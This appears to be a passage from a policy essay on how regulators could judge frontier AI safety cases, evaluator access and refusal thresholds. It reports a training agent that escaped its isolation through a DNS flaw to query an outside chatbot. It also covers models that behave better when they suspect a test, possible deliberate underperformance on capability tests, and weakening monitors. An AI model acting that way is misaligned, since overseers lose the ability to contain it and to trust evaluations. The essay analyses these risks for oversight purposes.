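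OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) accepts part of this criticism. The company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. A regulator could reasonably require the documentation now and phase in stricter standards over time.

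### What OpenAI's own documents supply

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers a model from training through staff use to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, the company may halt training or withhold the release. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Alignment and filters matter more once the public can use the model.

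OpenAI's response to an incident on 20 September 2026 is a good example of compensating measures, with numbers that an inspector could check. An agent in training got round its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

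A regulator can use those figures to see where the delay was. A control that acts in 35 seconds would have saved little time that day if staff had still needed two hours to decide to use it. A developer that promises to withdraw a model within a day should therefore run drills and report the whole time from the first alert to the shutdown.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and EU rules, describes more evidence that a regulator could ask for. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". It treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do. When it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as having crossed it. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level,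 OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

The framework also uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second of three tiers if, compared with those tools, it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. But OpenAI describes how it accepts a risk without giving a figure for the acceptable level, and a list of "foreseeable conditions" is weaker than a fixed expiry date because the company can reconsider when it chooses.

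There is some evidence that OpenAI applies its own bar. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Outsiders cannot tell from that phrase how high the bar was or how far the model fell short. If OpenAI had published a precise claim and the measured shortfall, its decision would have shown other developers and regulators what counts as inadequate.

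### Outside assessors and what they can publish

Developers have recently made more progress on independent checks than on the other items. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their reasoning and conclusions.

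Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers work in Anthropic's offices on company laptops. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may comment publicly on the removals, including whether it thinks they were justified.

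OpenAI announced similar agreements in mid-November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

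Earlier in the year, the limits had hardly mattered. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR reported that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions. The subject may explain much of the difference, because that report was about the risk that AI agents inside the companies act against their developers' intentions, while research speed is close to the companies' most closely guarded commercial secrets.

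Evaluators given access can still disagree with the developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A regulator would want to know about the second finding, because a developer assessing its own models has an incentive to judge them further from the threshold.

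Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He wrote before the October terms appeared, but they do not remove his main objection. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for an authority that the bank cannot dismiss.

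A regulator could fix this without replacing the evaluators. It could appoint or approve them, set their scope, and receive the unredacted report, while the public gets the conclusions and a list of what was left out. A developer would then have little reason to withhold evidence from the regulator on the grounds that competitors might exploit it. Access alone is not enough, however. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

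Governments have some of that expertise but do not always have the powers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". OpenAI has backed two California bills that would help fill the gap: SB 813, on independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors.

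### Models that suspect a test

All of these checks assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a clean result may reveal little about its behaviour in ordinary use.

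If a developer runs 3,000 test conversations without a failure, that would normally put an upper limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of them and behaved better for that reason, only 120 conversations would be informative, and the limit would rise to 2.5%. It would be higher still if the model had suspicions it did not write down. However, a model that suspects a test does not necessarily act differently, so 2.5% is a pessimistic estimate that the developer may be able to disprove.

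It could do so by comparing how the model behaves in conversations where it mentions a test and in those where it does not, or by making the tests more realistic. OpenAI already replays records of its staff's real coding sessions to see how a new model tends to behave, according to 日本時事新聞. For Larch, the further training is the better check, since a model that deliberately gave wrong answers about the chemicals would probably improve much faster than the reference. Larch's model did improve faster, so the regulator should treat the score of 31% as a minimum estimate of what the model knows.

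Monitoring after release can catch behaviour that tests missed, but it is also getting weaker. Developers often use one AI model to watch another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A developer that offers monitoring as a compensating measure should therefore measure how often its monitor catches planted misbehaviour, and repeat the measurement for every new model. Annual reviews would be far too infrequent.

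### Does accepting less reward bad design?

A major advantage of strict duties is that developers plan for them. A developer that knows it will have to remove dangerous subjects on demand has an incentive to filter its data before training, keep records of what went into each model, and store risky material in separate components. A flexible regulator weakens that incentive, because a developer can train on everything, keep no records, and then truthfully report that removal is infeasible.

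The size of this incentive depends on how often the regulator refuses files. Suppose that designing for removal costs a developer $20 million, preparing a file like Larch's costs $2 million, and retraining after a refusal costs $300 million. If the developer is certain to receive an order, designing for removal is cheaper once the regulator refuses more than about 6% of files. If the chance of receiving an order is only one in five, the regulator has to refuse about a third of them. A regulator that seldom inspects developers therefore has to refuse a much larger share of files to keep the careless design from being cheaper.

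A law that accepts nothing short of complete removal can discourage thorough testing. A developer that searches hard for leftovers and reports them documents its own violation, while one that tests lightly can honestly declare that it found nothing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to set agreed safeguards now and strengthen them later, so that perfect "does not become the enemy of good". OpenAI benefits from that approach, but that does not invalidate the argument.

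A regulator can resolve much of the conflict by treating old models differently from new ones. If a developer trained a model before the duty existed, the regulator can accept that removal is infeasible and focus on what remains. For later models, it should ask whether removal would have been feasible if the developer had planned for it. The company that hired the trawler in *Maritime National Fish* lost on similar grounds, because it had chosen to give its licences to other boats. Larch could claim infeasibility once, but if it put the same 40,000 documents into its next model, the regulator should refuse a second file, however good the measurements were.

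Competition makes this harder, because a developer that designs for compliance may fall behind one that doesn't. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared rules under which every leading developer would have to show adequate safeguards at each new threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. Until someone specifies that evidence, a developer can support the rules without knowing whether it would pass.

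### When the regulator should refuse

Larch's file was good enough for a hazard that might kill 20 people. Suppose the documents had instead taught people to make a pathogen that could kill two million, 100,000 times as many. To keep the expected number of deaths the same, the chance of a successful attack would have to be 100,000 times smaller. To support that claim in the same way, Larch would need 150 million hours of failed attacks, or 75,000 people working for a year. No developer can run that test, so no measured residual could justify keeping the model in service.

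The regulator would have to demand different evidence. The developer could filter documents on the subject out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and show that the model never learned the subject and that further training does not quickly teach it. Or it could offer the capability only to people it has vetted, as OpenAI does with Rosalind, its life sciences model. If the developer can do neither, the regulator should forbid deployment.

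Irreversibility matters as much as the number of deaths. Larch can turn off its chemistry answers within a day, so it can carry out the consequence it promised. A developer that has published its weights cannot recall them, and people can undo the model's safeguards with a little further training. That developer should have to meet the highest standard before release, because it will have no later chance to correct a mistake.

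| Harm if the safeguards fail | The developer runs the model itself | The developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A private phone number leaks | Short file: extraction tests, a filter, the date of the next training run | The same tests on the bare weights, without the filter |
| Dozens of deaths | Full file, as in Larch's case | Refuse if further training that an attacker could afford restores the knowledge |
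| Thousands of deaths or more | Refuse unless the model never learned the subject or only vetted people can use it | Refuse if further training by well-funded experts restores the knowledge |

The scale should also cover the period before release. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required the company to sufficiently reduce the risks associated with a model's "High" capability before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability also needed safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had rated Critical, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws without step-by-step guidance. A regulator that acts only at release would be too late for such a model, because the model could do damage from inside the company.

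METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments to stop development if dangerous capabilities appear before the developer has suitable safeguards. A regulator could make those commitments enforceable by requiring the developer to name the capability, the test and the person who can order the halt. It should refuse any submission that omits one of these, because the commitment would then depend on a decision that nobody is responsible for making.

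A refusal should state which item failed and what evidence would change the decision. If the regulator turned Larch down, the company could apply again with the replacement model, which it trained without the documents. The outside laboratory would have to write new questions to replace the original 400, because Larch would have seen the results and might have trained against them.
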